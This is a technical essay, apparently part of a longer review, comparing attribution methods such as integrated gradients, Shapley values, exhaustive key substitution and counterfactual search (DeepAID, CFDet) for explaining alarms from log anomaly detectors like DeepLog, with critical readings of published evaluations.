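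For event keys, that version is simple to work out. Let position $t$ keep its real key with probability $\lambda_t$ and otherwise hold a key drawn from normal logs, and let $\lambda_t$ rise from 0 to 1. In the example with an exception and an interruption, suppose the only alternative at each position is the routine event. The detector then raises the alarm with probability $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, whether it computes $f$, $g$ or $h$, because the three agree on every real window. If both probabilities rise together, each event's score is

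$$\int_0^1 \lambda\, d\lambda = \tfrac12 .$$

The Shapley–Shubik method also gives this answer, and the two methods agree in general. If each real key appears at a random time between 0 and 1, then at time $\lambda$ every other key has already appeared with probability $\lambda$. Integrating over $\lambda$ therefore gives the key's average effect over all the orders in which the keys could appear, which is its Shapley value.

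This path therefore removes the dependence on the model's behaviour between keys, but it introduces a different kind of unfamiliar input. Each position draws its key independently, so the resulting window may contain only real keys but in an order that no program would log.

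## What do methods that use only real key sequences offer, and what do they cost?

We can explain an alarm without gradients or paths by changing some of the keys in the window and rerunning the detector. Each rerun shows exactly how the detector responds to that sequence of keys. We also don't need a smooth substitute for the alarm decision, because we can check directly whether a change moves the observed key into DeepLog's top nine.

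With ten events and 29 keys, the cheapest of these methods takes ten extra runs and the exact Shapley value takes about a thousand.

### Ten single removals

The simplest method removes one event at a time, either by deleting it or by replacing it with a routine one, and records the change in output. Deletion and replacement have different effects. For example, in the normal sequence 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26, a detector with a window of three keys predicts the 26 from 11, 9, 11. If we delete the 9 from the log, the window becomes 5, 11, 11, so an 11 has also moved and a 5 has entered from outside the window. If we replace the 9 with 22, the window becomes 11, 22, 11 and the other keys stay where they were.

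In a detector that reads whole sessions, deleting an event moves every later event up one place, so a Transformer that adds a position vector to each key gets different inputs at all those places. Deletion therefore estimates what would have happened if the program had not logged the event, including the effects of this shift, while replacement isolates the effect of the key at its position.

Replacing events one at a time misses redundant events. Suppose a window contains two ERROR events, either of which is enough for an alarm, and the output is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. Replacing either one with a routine event leaves the other, so the output stays at 1. Both events therefore score zero, although replacing both would stop the alarm.

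Running the test in the other direction solves this case but takes about ten more runs. We start from a window of routine events and insert one real event at a time, and each ERROR alone raises the output from 0 to 1. But if a window has three errors and any two trigger the alarm, the alarm still fires after we remove one error and doesn't fire when we insert only one, so all three errors score zero in both directions.

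### 280 single substitutions

Replacing the key at each position with every other key takes $10 \times 28 = 280$ runs. These runs give the exact effect of each replacement, which the first-order formula estimates with varying accuracy. They also show which single replacements stop the alarm.

Turning the 28 effects at a position into one score requires averaging them, and the choice of weights can change the score's sign. In the earlier example, the detector outputs 1 for a routine ending, 2 for the exception that occurred and 4 for an interruption. If all three keys have equal weight, the average is 2.33 and the exception's score is $2 - 2.33 = -0.33$. If the weights instead match how often each key occurs there in normal logs, and those frequencies are 90% for the routine ending and 5% for each of the others, the average is 1.2 and the exception's score is $+0.8$.

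Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, weight each replacement by how likely it is in its context. They call this input marginalisation. If $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th token and $y$ is the predicted class, the probability without that token is

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{j} p(y \mid x_i = j,\, x_{-i})\; p(x_i = j \mid x_{-i}) .$$

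The first factor comes from running the classifier on the text with token $j$ inserted, and the second comes from BERT's prediction for a masked token. The score is the log-odds of the class with the original token minus the log-odds computed from this average.

In one of their examples, a classifier gives the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a lower probability than "a" in that position, so "not" gets less weight.

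BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the full sum needs that many runs for each token in the text. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescale the rest. With 29 keys, the full sum is small enough to compute without skipping any candidates.

Input marginalisation was tested by replacing the highest-scoring tokens, up to 20% of the text, with tokens drawn from BERT's predictions. The area under the probability curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for replacement with the unknown-word token and 0.528 for replacement with zero. The improvement is small, and the test favours input marginalisation because both draw replacements from the same distribution. Neutral words got an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation, against 0.175 with zero replacement. This result looks better, but it partly measures plausibility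 because people had labelled the words as neutral.

For a log detector, the weights could come from counting which keys occur between the same neighbours in normal sessions. They could also come from multiplying DeepLog's probability for each candidate key by its probabilities for the keys that follow, because the candidate's probability alone doesn't account for later events in the window.

Anomalies add a difficulty because their context may also be abnormal. If an exception and an interruption always occur together, each one predicts the other almost perfectly. The most plausible replacement for the exception is then the exception itself, so both events score close to zero. Kim and colleagues also give a version that replaces two tokens jointly. With 29 keys, replacing every pair of events in every possible way takes $45 \times 28^2 = 35{,}280$ runs.

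### The Shapley value and its 1,024 subsets

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, takes every combination of events into account. Choose a baseline window of real keys. For any set $S$ of positions, let $v(S)$ be the detector's output when those positions hold their real keys and all the others hold the baseline's. With $n$ positions, the score for position $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

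As before, this is key $i$'s average effect over all the orders in which we could insert the real keys. The scores satisfy completeness. A window of ten keys has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, and running the model once on each gives all ten scores.

Suppose two events, an exception and an interruption, interact. The output is the loss for the next key, so a high value means the key was unexpected. The loss is 1 on the baseline, 2 with only the exception, 3 with only the interruption and 8 with both.

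| Order of insertion | Change from the exception | Change from the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Exception, then interruption | 2 − 1 = 1 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Interruption, then exception | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 4 |

The Shapley values sum to 7, the full rise from 1 to 8. Removing one event at a time would give 5 and 6, which sum to 11 because each includes the whole interaction, $8 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 4$. Each event's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

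Splitting the interaction equally hides what kind of interaction it is. Two ERROR events each get a Shapley value of ½ whether either one is enough for an alarm or the alarm needs both. An operator would want to know which case applies, because preventing one error stops the alarm only when both are needed. The interaction itself is −1 when either error is enough and +1 when both are needed. With only two or three changed events, showing the operator all the outputs is more useful than averaging them.

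### When integrated gradients gives the same answer

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to calculate Shapley values by integrating along a straight line, and his result shows when IG agrees with them. Let $\lambda_t$ be the mixing weight at position $t$, which is 0 for the baseline key and 1 for the real key. Owen extended $v$ to fractional weights by averaging over random mixtures of the two windows, as the path through probabilities does:

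$$M(\lambda) = \sum_S v(S) \prod_{t\in S}\lambda_t \prod_{t\notin S}(1-\lambda_t) .$$

This function equals $v(S)$ whenever all the weights are 0 or 1, and it is linear in each weight when the others stay fixed. If all the weights equal $\alpha$, its slope with respect to $\lambda_i$ is

$$\sum_{S\not\ni i} \alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{n-|S|-1}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big] .$$

Integrating $\alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{n-|S|-1}$ from 0 to 1 gives $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$, which is the weight in the Shapley formula. IG applied to $M$ therefore gives the Shapley values.

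The outputs on the real windows fully determine a function that is linear in each weight. So if the detector's output is linear in each position's mixing weight, it equals $M$, and IG gives its Shapley values. For example, with the two ERROR events, the function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ is 1 if either error is present. Its slope in $x_1$ along the path is $1 - \alpha$, which integrates to ½. The earlier function $g = x_1x_2^2$ is not linear in $x_2$, and IG gives ⅓ and ⅔.

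If the condition held, IG would save a lot of computation. With ten positions, the slope along the path would be a polynomial of degree at most nine, which a standard integration rule (Gauss–Legendre) integrates exactly from five points. But an LSTM passes the mixing weights through nonlinear functions, so there is no reason to expect the condition to hold. One way to check is to run the detector at the midpoint of the path and compare its output with $M$, which at that point equals the average output over all 1,024 subsets. A clear difference rules out the condition, but a match doesn't prove it.

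IG generally corresponds to a different rule from the Shapley value. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) identifies the Shapley value with one baseline as the Shapley–Shubik method, and IG as the Aumann–Shapley method for continuous functions. Aumann–Shapley suits quantities that can vary continuously, which event keys cannot.

### Why there is more than one Shapley value

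The Shapley value is often recommended because it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that it is unique only once $v$ has been defined. Authors define a "missing" feature in different ways, which changes $v$ and can produce very different scores.

They compare three definitions. Baseline Shapley replaces the missing features with their values from one chosen input. Random-baseline Shapley averages the scores over many such inputs. The conditional version averages the model's output over the data points that match the known features, so it never mixes values from different inputs.

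The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model computes $y^2$ and doesn't use $x$. The data contain the points $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ in equal numbers and, very rarely, $(5,5)$. The average output is about 2.5, and the output at $(5,5)$ is 25. Only this point has $x = 5$ or $y = 5$, so knowing either value raises the conditional average to 25. The two features therefore share the difference equally and get about 11.25 each. Similarly, for a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, the conditional version gave those seven features non-zero scores, while baseline Shapley gave them zero.

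If a warning always precedes an exception, the conditional version would credit the warning even if the detector ignored it. This could help someone looking for the cause of a failure, but it misdescribes the detector. The conditional version also fails when an exception never occurs in normal sessions, because there are no matching sessions to average over.

Baseline Shapley avoids both problems, but it runs the detector on mixtures of two windows, which may be sequences that could not occur in a real log. It is still the better choice for explaining a detector, especially when the baseline is a nearby normal window, because there are then few mixtures to run and each is mostly a real sequence.

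### A Shapley study of DeepLog

Zou and Petrosian, in *Explainable AI* (2020), applied Shapley values to DeepLog. They defined $v(S)$ as the accuracy of anomaly detection on a test set when only the events in $S$ take part. The scores therefore measure how much each event contributes to the detector's accuracy over many sessions, and don't explain why the detector raised a particular alarm.

They used windows of three events, made up of two preceding events and the target event that DeepLog predicts. To limit the number of subsets, they calculated Shapley values at two levels. At the upper level, the players were seven groups of sequences, one for each target event. At the lower level, the players were the pairs of events that preceded a given target. They multiplied each sequence's lower-level score by its group's score to get its final score.

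On a test set of 15,000 short sequences from HDFS, the group for event E11 scored 0.415 and the group for E2 only 0.0011. The sequences E7, E7, E11 and E5, E5, E11 were among those with the highest final scores. Zou and Petrosian conclude that the anomalies are concentrated in these sequences, but this doesn't follow, because a sequence can also matter for accuracy by being common and helping DeepLog recognise normal sessions. After multiplication, the scores also no longer sum to the total unless the lower-level scores in every group sum to 1.

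Shapley values need only the model's outputs, so they also work for detectors without gradients. Zou and Petrosian explained a decision tree with 14 event types, which required 16,383 subsets of those types. *SXAD* (Alam, Kifayat and colleagues, 2024) applied Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values from a sample of subsets, to several models for HDFS logs, including decision trees and random forests.

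### Where exact computation stops being practical

The table gives the number of detector runs each method needs, not counting the run on the original window.

| Method | 10 events, 29 keys | 20 events, 29 keys | 10 events, 30,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| All single substitutions | 280 | 560 | 299,990 |
| Exact Shapley values, one baseline | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
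| All substitutions of two events | 35,280 | 148,960 | about 40 billion |

IG with 50 steps needs 50 gradient evaluations in each of these cases. A gradient evaluation includes a backward pass and takes roughly as much compute as three ordinary runs, so 50 steps take about as much as 150 runs. For a DeepLog window, all 280 substitutions therefore take about twice as much compute as 50-step IG. At 300 steps, the top of the range that IG's inventors recommend, IG takes nearly as much compute as exact Shapley values.

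If a detector can process 10,000 windows a second in batches, computing exact Shapley values takes a tenth of a second for a window of ten events, under two minutes for 20, almost an hour for 25 and about 30 hours for 30. This makes them impractical for routine alarms at around 20 events. For substitutions, the limit is vocabulary size. Testing every possible replacement of one key in a ten-event window takes 0.03 seconds with a vocabulary of 29 keys, one second with 1,000 and 30 seconds with 30,000.

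Longer windows require sampling random orders of insertion. In a 20-event window, each order takes 19 new runs, so 100 orders take about 1,900 runs, compared with about a million for the exact calculation. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In a ten-event window, 100 orders take about 900 runs, nearly as many as the exact calculation, so the exact calculation is better.

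### Searching for a normal window

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the window that would have prevented the alarm. It returns the changed window instead of a list of scores. It replaces both of the two ERROR events if either alone is enough for an alarm, and only one if the alarm requires both.

With ten events and 29 keys, we can run all 280 single substitutions and, if none works, all 35,280 double ones. There are about 2.6 million triple substitutions, so a smarter search becomes worthwhile at that point.

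With a next-key detector, replacing an event can remove the alarm we are explaining but cause a new one elsewhere. The replacement affects the detector's check of that event and its predictions for the next ten events, so we need to rerun the detector on all eleven steps to be sure that the edited log is normal.

### DeepAID

In *DeepAID*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed a counterfactual search for security detectors trained only on normal data. They argue that such a detector has never learned what an attack looks like, so an explanation should show how an anomaly deviates from normal data. DeepAID finds a nearby input that the detector classifies as normal, called the reference, and shows how the anomaly differs from it.

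Their version for DeepLog represents a sequence as one-hot vectors $x_1, \dots, x_t$, where $x_t$ is the observed next key and the others are its history. It treats the sequence as abnormal if the probability of $x_t$ is below a threshold $\tau$, instead of using the top-nine rule. The search minimises

$$D = \max\big(0,\; \tau + \varepsilon - p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big) ,$$

which reaches zero once the probability is above the threshold by a small margin $\varepsilon$, 0.01 by default. Every vector in the finished reference must still be one-hot, so the result contains only real keys.

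DeepAID first decides whether to blame the observed key or its history. It blames the observed key if two conditions hold:

- The largest entry in the gradient of $D$ is below 0.01, which suggests that changing the history would hardly help.
- The detector gives its favourite next key a probability above 0.3.

In that case, DeepAID replaces the observed key with the most likely key and stops. Otherwise, it searches for a different history by letting the one-hot entries take fractional values and adjusting them with the Adam optimiser. After each step, it keeps the change where the gradient is largest and restores everything else to the original. It returns a sequence of one-hot vectors after at most 20 steps.

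Han and colleagues illustrate both outcomes on HDFS with histories of five keys. Their key numbers differ from those of Bhusal and colleagues. In the first example, keys 11, 9, 18, 25, 26 precede key 17, "Failed to transfer block". DeepAID attributes the anomaly to key 17 and replaces it with key 11, the routine end of a responder. In the second, keys 26, 18, 25, 11, 9 precede a second key 9. DeepAID attributes the anomaly to the history and replaces the initial 26, an update to the block map, with 5, "Receiving block". Han and colleagues suggest that the detector flagged the sequence because the update had no earlier operation on the block, but say that an expert would have to confirm this.

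The gradient condition is weak for the most surprising keys. In an anomaly, the gradient of $D$ is minus the gradient of the observed key's probability $p$, and the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. If $p$ is 0.001, an entry can reach 0.01 only if the slope of $\log p$ is 10, which corresponds to a predicted change in probability by a factor of about 22,000. DeepAID will therefore tend to attribute the anomaly to a very unlikely key even if changing one event in the history would have made that key normal. The condition also uses raw one-hot gradients, so it depends on their arbitrary off-simplex component. Running the 280 substitutions would show directly whether any single change to the history makes the observed key acceptable.

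Both kinds of explanation can be valid for the same alarm. Replacing the observed key with the key the detector ranks highest always clears the alarm, so the two conditions can be used to select among possible explanations, but they don't identify a unique cause.

To evaluate DeepAID, Han and colleagues trained DeepLog on 5,000 normal HDFS samples and explained 5,000 anomalies. Their main measure is the share of anomalies that become normal when the reference's values replace the original ones at the positions identified as responsible. With up to three positions, this share was about 95%, and it varied by less than two percentage points as they changed the thresholds in the two conditions. So about one reference in 20 was not normal, which one more run of the detector would have revealed. The 95% also includes the alarms that DeepAID cleared by inserting the key the detector rates most likely,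 a change that is almost guaranteed to succeed.

In Han and colleagues' tests, DeepAID was at least 100 times faster than most of the other methods, and only DeepLIFT, which also uses backpropagation, was similarly fast. But several competitors, including LIME and DeepLIFT, explained a substitute classifier trained on normal data and artificial anomalies, not the detector itself. The tests did not include exhaustive substitution, which would have been the most informative comparison for a vocabulary this small.

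### Counterfactuals by removing events

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Anomaly Detection in Sequential Data via Counterfactual Explanations*, remove events instead of replacing them. Their detector, Deep SVDD, uses an LSTM to turn a sequence into a vector and raises an alarm if the vector is far from the centre of the normal ones. Their explanation method, CFDet, trains a second LSTM to mark the anomalous events. Training rewards it for marking few, mostly consecutive events that lie far from the centre on their own and whose removal leaves the rest of the sequence close to it. The choice to mark an event is binary and has no useful gradient, so they train this second LSTM by reinforcement learning.

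Once trained, CFDet explains an alarm in a single pass, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with sequence length. But training it requires a large set of detected anomalies. The paper also describes removing an event as multiplying it by zero. Taken literally, this leaves a blank in the sequence, so the detector's input would no longer consist only of real keys.

The 2022 paper compares CFDet with attention weights and Shapley values. *Achieving Counterfactual Explanation for Sequence Anomaly Detection* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds DeepAID to the comparison. The datasets are BGL and Thunderbird, which contain supercomputer logs, and CERT, which contains simulated employee activity. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for finding the events labelled as anomalous in windows of 20 events. I have added the approximate score for marking every event as anomalous.

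| Data | Anomalous events per anomalous window | CFDet | Shapley | DeepAID | Marking every event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 86% | 99.1 | 98.2 | 94.3 | 92 |
| Thunderbird | 15% | 95.0 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 26 |
| CERT | 12% | 94.8 | 72.7 | 48.9 | 21 |

BGL hardly distinguishes the methods, because marking every event as anomalous already scores well. CFDet is clearly ahead on Thunderbird and CERT, but its results are not directly comparable with DeepAID's, because DeepAID explained DeepLog while CFDet and Shapley explained Deep SVDD. DeepAID also looks for a small change that clears the alarm, which doesn't require finding every anomalous event. It recovered only 48% of them on Thunderbird and 39% on CERT.

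The comparison with Shapley values is fairer, since both methods explained the same detector. Shapley found 94% of the anomalous events on Thunderbird, but a third of the events it marked were normal. It marked every event with a positive score, however small, so a higher cut-off might have worked better. More fundamentally, the F1 scores are only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because the labels record which events were anomalous, not which ones the detector relied on.

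### Gradients propose, real runs check

For larger inputs, we can use first-order estimates to pick the most promising single substitutions, then run the detector on those and report only the measured effects. An inaccurate estimate may make us miss a good candidate, but it can't make a reported effect wrong.

A window of 100 events with 1,000 possible keys has 99,900 single substitutions. Checking the 200 that the gradient ranks highest takes one gradient evaluation and 200 model runs. Another 200 chosen at random are worth running too. If some of these have larger effects than the top candidates, the gradient is a poor guide for this window and the search needs more runs.

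Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019) build the check into a counterfactual search in *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*. Their method, CADEX, follows the gradient through fractional one-hot entries, as DeepAID does. At every step, it also makes a valid copy by setting the largest entry for each categorical feature to 1 and the rest to 0, then runs the model on that copy. The search stops only when the valid copy gets the desired result. They tested CADEX on a loan-approval neural network, but the same stopping rule would have caught DeepAID's failed references. If CADEX finds nothing, a valid counterfactual may still exist.

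The combination can still miss redundant events. Suppose either of two ERROR events is enough to raise an alarm. When both are present, the gradient of $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ is zero for each event, so neither is selected for checking, and checking either one alone would show no effect. Replacing several events at once with those from a normal window avoids this problem. If replacing half the window stops the alarm, we can restore the original events one at a time, leaving each one in place unless the alarm returns. This takes at most five more runs for a ten-event window, and the events that remain replaced are all necessary to that explanation.

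## What happened when attributions were run on log anomaly detectors?

A DeepLog window is small enough to test every replacement of a single event key, but researchers who explain log detectors have mostly used general-purpose attribution methods instead. Few have checked the scores against the detector's behavior.

### Seven methods and one window

Bhusal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their DeepLog network reached 95.28% precision, 93.37% recall and an F1 score of 94.32% on HDFS. They took one window that the network had flagged (4, 10, 9, 13, 6, 7, 10, 13, 6, 10) and scored its ten keys with the gradient, gradient × input, IG, LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT and occlusion. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Occlusion replaces one input at a time with a baseline value and records the change in output.

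The gradient, gradient × input and DeepLIFT gave the highest score to key 4, which records the start of a block transfer. Other methods gave key 4 a negative score. IG, LIME and occlusion ranked key 10 highest, which records the routine end of a packet responder. Key 10 occurs three times in the window, and the paper's text doesn't specify which occurrence ranked first. None of these six methods ranked an exception highest, although six of the ten keys record exceptions or an interruption.

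Bhusal and colleagues showed the results to a security expert with more than ten years of experience, who knew the HDFS logs but not explanation methods. The expert needed help interpreting the colours and was surprised that several methods had marked key 4 as very important. The expert thought key 10 should have come first and key 4 should not have appeared at all. The expert also wanted confidence levels, because it was hard to know which method to believe without them.

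This result comes from one window and one expert, whose opinion is evidence about plausibility. If DeepLog did rely on key 4, IG's agreement with the expert is evidence against IG. Bhusal and colleagues also conclude that backpropagation-based methods find relevant features better than perturbation-based ones, but that finding comes from their case study of malicious PDF files. They report no faithfulness score for the logs.

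All seven methods explained the same network on the same window, so the disagreement can't come from the parser, the training run or the choice of alarm. It must come from the methods or their settings, and the paper doesn't allow us to narrow it down much further:

- Some disagreement is expected, because a gradient measures a slope at one point while IG and occlusion measure a change over a distance.
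- The paper doesn't state the baselines, so the methods may have compared key 4 with different events.
- It doesn't state the explained output or the key coding either, and gradient × input depends on both.
- LIME and SHAP usually rely on random samples, so their rankings might change on a second run.
- Key 4 occurs only at the start of the window, so its score could reflect its position as much as the event.

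If occlusion used a real key as its baseline, its scores are the exact effects of replacing each key with that one, and the gradient was wrong about which of the ten replacements mattered most. If the baseline was a value that no log produces, we learn little more from occlusion than from the other methods. Running all 280 single substitutions would have provided a reference for checking every method in the comparison.

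### The eleventh event

The same study includes an eleven-row table for DeepAID, the counterfactual search by Han and colleagues. DeepAID leaves the first ten keys unchanged and, in the eleventh row, replaces key 9, an exception, with key 1, "Verification succeeded". Key 9 is the observed next key, which the seven attribution methods could not have scored because it isn't one of the ten inputs.

DeepAID normally attributes an anomaly to the observed key only if the gradient with respect to the history is close to zero. If Bhusal and colleagues kept that condition, all ten gradients were tiny. The colours show relative magnitude, so the largest score would still appear dark green.

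*Leveraging Log Instructions in Log-based Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that ten of the 29 HDFS keys appear only in anomalous blocks, which is another reason to suspect that the ten keys in the window hardly mattered. A DeepLog network trained on normal sessions never encounters these anomaly-only keys, so it learns to give them a low probability after any history. If key 9 is one of them, almost any ten keys before it would have led to the same alarm. Some of the exceptions inside the window may also be anomaly-only keys. If so, the scores at their positions depend partly on weights that training never adjusted.

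An operator therefore wants to know why the observed event was unexpected and which earlier events made it so. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in System Call Sequences* (2026), a poster on the calls that programs make to an operating system, addresses these questions separately. Its network predicts the next call, and the loss for each observed call, $-\log p$, measures how unexpected that call was. To show which earlier calls influenced the prediction, it uses attention rollout, which traces attention weights back through the layers.

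Another option is to make the observed event an input. *InterpretableSAD* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier to distinguish normal sequences from artificial anomalies, then uses an interpretation method to find the events responsible. The classifier reads the whole sequence, so any event in it can receive a score.

Cheng and colleagues raise the same problem about an earlier detector's attention weights, which show what contributed to predicting the next event but are not strictly related to the anomaly. They also consider gradient-based explanation hard to use on discrete sequences, which is one reason their method, CFDet, removes events instead.

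### Attention scores and root causes

In *Walk the Talk*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested whether log detectors attend to the right events. After surveying reliability engineers at a large cloud provider, they defined "diagnostic faithfulness" as diagnostic causality and diagnostic consistency. Causality means that the detector identifies the root-cause event when it detects an anomaly, and consistency means that its prediction agrees with the events it treats as most significant.

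To test causality, they ranked the events in each anomalous sequence by attention and counted how often a root cause came near the top. To test consistency, they removed the event with the most attention and measured how often the detector's confidence changed in the direction that supports the verdict, which they call the support rate. The results below are percentages for the Thunderbird logs. FaithLog is their own detector.

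| Detector | Root cause ranked first | Root cause in top five | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogRobust | 17.2 | 43.1 | 71.4 |
| PLELog | 17.4 | 38.4 | 70.7 |
| NeuralLog | 13.6 | 53.5 | 40.4 |
| SwissLog | 6.7 | 29.5 | 62.8 |
| FaithLog | 34.1 | 55.9 | 82.7 |

The first test doesn't measure faithfulness in the sense used so far, because a detector can raise a correct alarm for the wrong reason. A low hit rate could mean that the detector relied on something else, or that its attention weights don't reflect what it relied on.

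The support rate comes closer, but the paper confusingly says that a fall in confidence after the removal means the event had been suppressing the result, which is backwards. FaithLog's training rewards a fall in confidence and it has the highest support rate, so the rate probably counts falls. Even then, it records only whether removing the event lowered confidence, not by how much. He and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove a random event. If that also lowered confidence in about 60% of cases, the existing detectors' average of 61.3% would mean their attention carries no information.

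FaithLog changes the detector to improve both scores. It computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other, so the result can count against an event being the root cause. A separate component learns to score events by comparing normal and anomalous sequences. It is trained to give the top event in an anomalous sequence a higher score than any event in a normal one. Training then pulls the attention weights towards these scores. The consistency rule removes the event with the most attention during training and penalises the detector if its confidence doesn't drop.

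On BGL, FaithLog ranked a root cause first in 70.0% of cases, against 44.3% for the best existing detector. On a company's own logs, it did so in 58.4%, against 52.5%. Its support rates were also the highest on both datasets, but that is less impressive because the support rate measures almost exactly what the consistency rule trains. A network could satisfy the rule by treating any sequence with a missing event as more normal, and removing random events would again test for this. The experiments also used attention weights, so they don't show how gradient scores would have done on the same detectors.

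### Gradient methods in current security tools

*AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that finds anomalies in uploaded logs and explains them. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 4,000 HDFS samples detects the anomalies, and GPT-4o writes the replies. One tab shows word-level attributions from Captum and attention weights displayed with BERTViz. The paper doesn't name the Captum method. The written report on each explanation relies on attention. It lists the words that received the most attention and the attention heads that concentrated on the fewest words.

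RoBERTa was 99.6% accurate on 500 test samples, but only about 23 of these were anomalies, and it missed about two of them. Thirteen people, one of them a security analyst, evaluated the explanations. Most found the chatbot's explanations helpful, especially its suggested actions. Seven either found the visualisations not useful or didn't use them, and four found them very useful. Some of the problems were technical, with displays timing out or returning raw HTML. This feedback gives some evidence about usability, but nobody tested whether removing or replacing the highlighted words would have changed RoBERTa's prediction.

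Biswas, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied IG itself to network traffic classifiers in *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models*. They described each network connection in text, as a list of "feature is value" statements. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related model, to label the connections as benign, as web attacks or as DDoS attacks, which flood a service with traffic. They computed IG for the token embeddings and combined the scores into one per feature.

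Both models were very accurate. Their average F1 scores across the three classes were 0.970 for RoBERTa and 0.990 for DeBERTa. For benign traffic, IG scored the destination port, the number that identifies the service a connection is for, highest for RoBERTa. Biswas and colleagues point out that this may reflect a regularity of the dataset rather than harmless behaviour. DeBERTa's scores were spread over many features, which they interpret as a more robust strategy.

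The first observation is a useful suspicion that is easy to test by changing the port number in the text and seeing whether RoBERTa changes its answer. Biswas and colleagues didn't do this. They validated the scores by checking that they agreed with established knowledge about attacks, which again shows only that the scores are plausible.

The second observation is harder to accept because the paper doesn't specify the baseline. DeBERTa's scores for DDoS traffic were low for all the features shown, and Biswas and colleagues suggest that the model combines many weak signals. But IG divides the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline among the features. If DeBERTa already classified the baseline text as a DDoS attack, the scores could be low because that difference was small.

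Every description uses the same words to name the features, such as "Flow Duration is", and only the numbers after them vary. With a padding or zero baseline, these fixed words also receive scores, although they can't distinguish an attack from normal traffic. Nelson's approach to microbe data would avoid this by keeping the feature names in the baseline and replacing only the values.

### From embedding dimensions back to log lines

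Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) had to turn scores for embedding dimensions into scores for log lines in *NLLog*, a detector without gradients. NLLog rewrites each log template as a short sentence, and a language model turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. NLLog then averages the vectors over the session, giving more weight to rare wording, and passes the result to an ensemble of decision trees.

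An exact algorithm for trees, TreeSHAP, gives each dimension $k$ of the average a Shapley value $\phi_k$. These values must then be divided among the log lines. If line $i$ has weight $w_i$ and vector $v_i$, and $u$ is the session's average, the line's score is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{384} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j} w_j}\cdot\frac{v_{i,k}}{u_k}\,\phi_k ,$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each line receives a share of $\phi_k$ in proportion to what it contributed to $u_k$. The shares in each dimension sum to 1, so the scores for the lines add up to the right total, but the individual shares can be extreme.

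Suppose a session has two lines of equal weight, whose values in some dimension are 1.0 and −0.9. The average is 0.05, and the lines' shares of it are 10 and −9. If $\phi_k = 0.2$, the lines get +2.0 and −1.8. If we add 1 to every vector in this dimension and raise the trees' thresholds by 1 to match, the classifier makes the same decisions and $\phi_k$ is still 0.2. But the values are now 2.0 and 0.1, so the lines get +0.19 and +0.01. The way $\phi_k$ is divided between lines therefore depends on the origin of the embedding space, much as gradient × input does.

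Ndichu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They describe the line scores as a ranking, not an exact Shapley decomposition, and say that large ratios near a zero average are only ranking signals.

They also tested the ranking by removing the top-ranked lines from correctly detected anomalies. This lowered the anomaly probability by an average of 0.55 on BGL and 1.00 on HDFS, where the verdict went from near-certain anomaly to near-certain normal. In the reverse test, inserting the top line raised the probability more than inserting a random one, but only by 0.03 on BGL and 0.07 on HDFS. The ranking evidently contains some information about the classifier, which is more than most work on log explanations has established.

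It agrees poorly with the labels, however. On BGL, the top line was never one that the administrators had labelled as anomalous, and neither was any of the top five. The first labelled line had a median rank of 8. Ndichu and colleagues explain that anomalies are spread over groups of related lines. This doesn't quite work as an explanation, because the more labelled lines a window has, the easier it is to hit one by luck. Either the classifier relies on unlabelled lines or the projection orders the lines badly. (All the reported hit rates are multiples of 10%, so the test may have used very few sessions.)

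One of their HDFS examples suggests that the classifier does use ordinary events. In a flagged session, a routine message about adding a block to a list for deletion occurred four times and had the highest score, +2.12. In a normal session, the same message occurred three times and scored −0.07. The only warning among the flagged session's four highest-scoring lines ranked fourth.

For a detector like this, measuring the effect of deleting each line also takes little computation. The sentence vectors don't change, so each deletion needs only a new average and a new prediction. With NLLog's median timings, that takes about 1.2 milliseconds per deletion, or 23 milliseconds for a session of 19 events.

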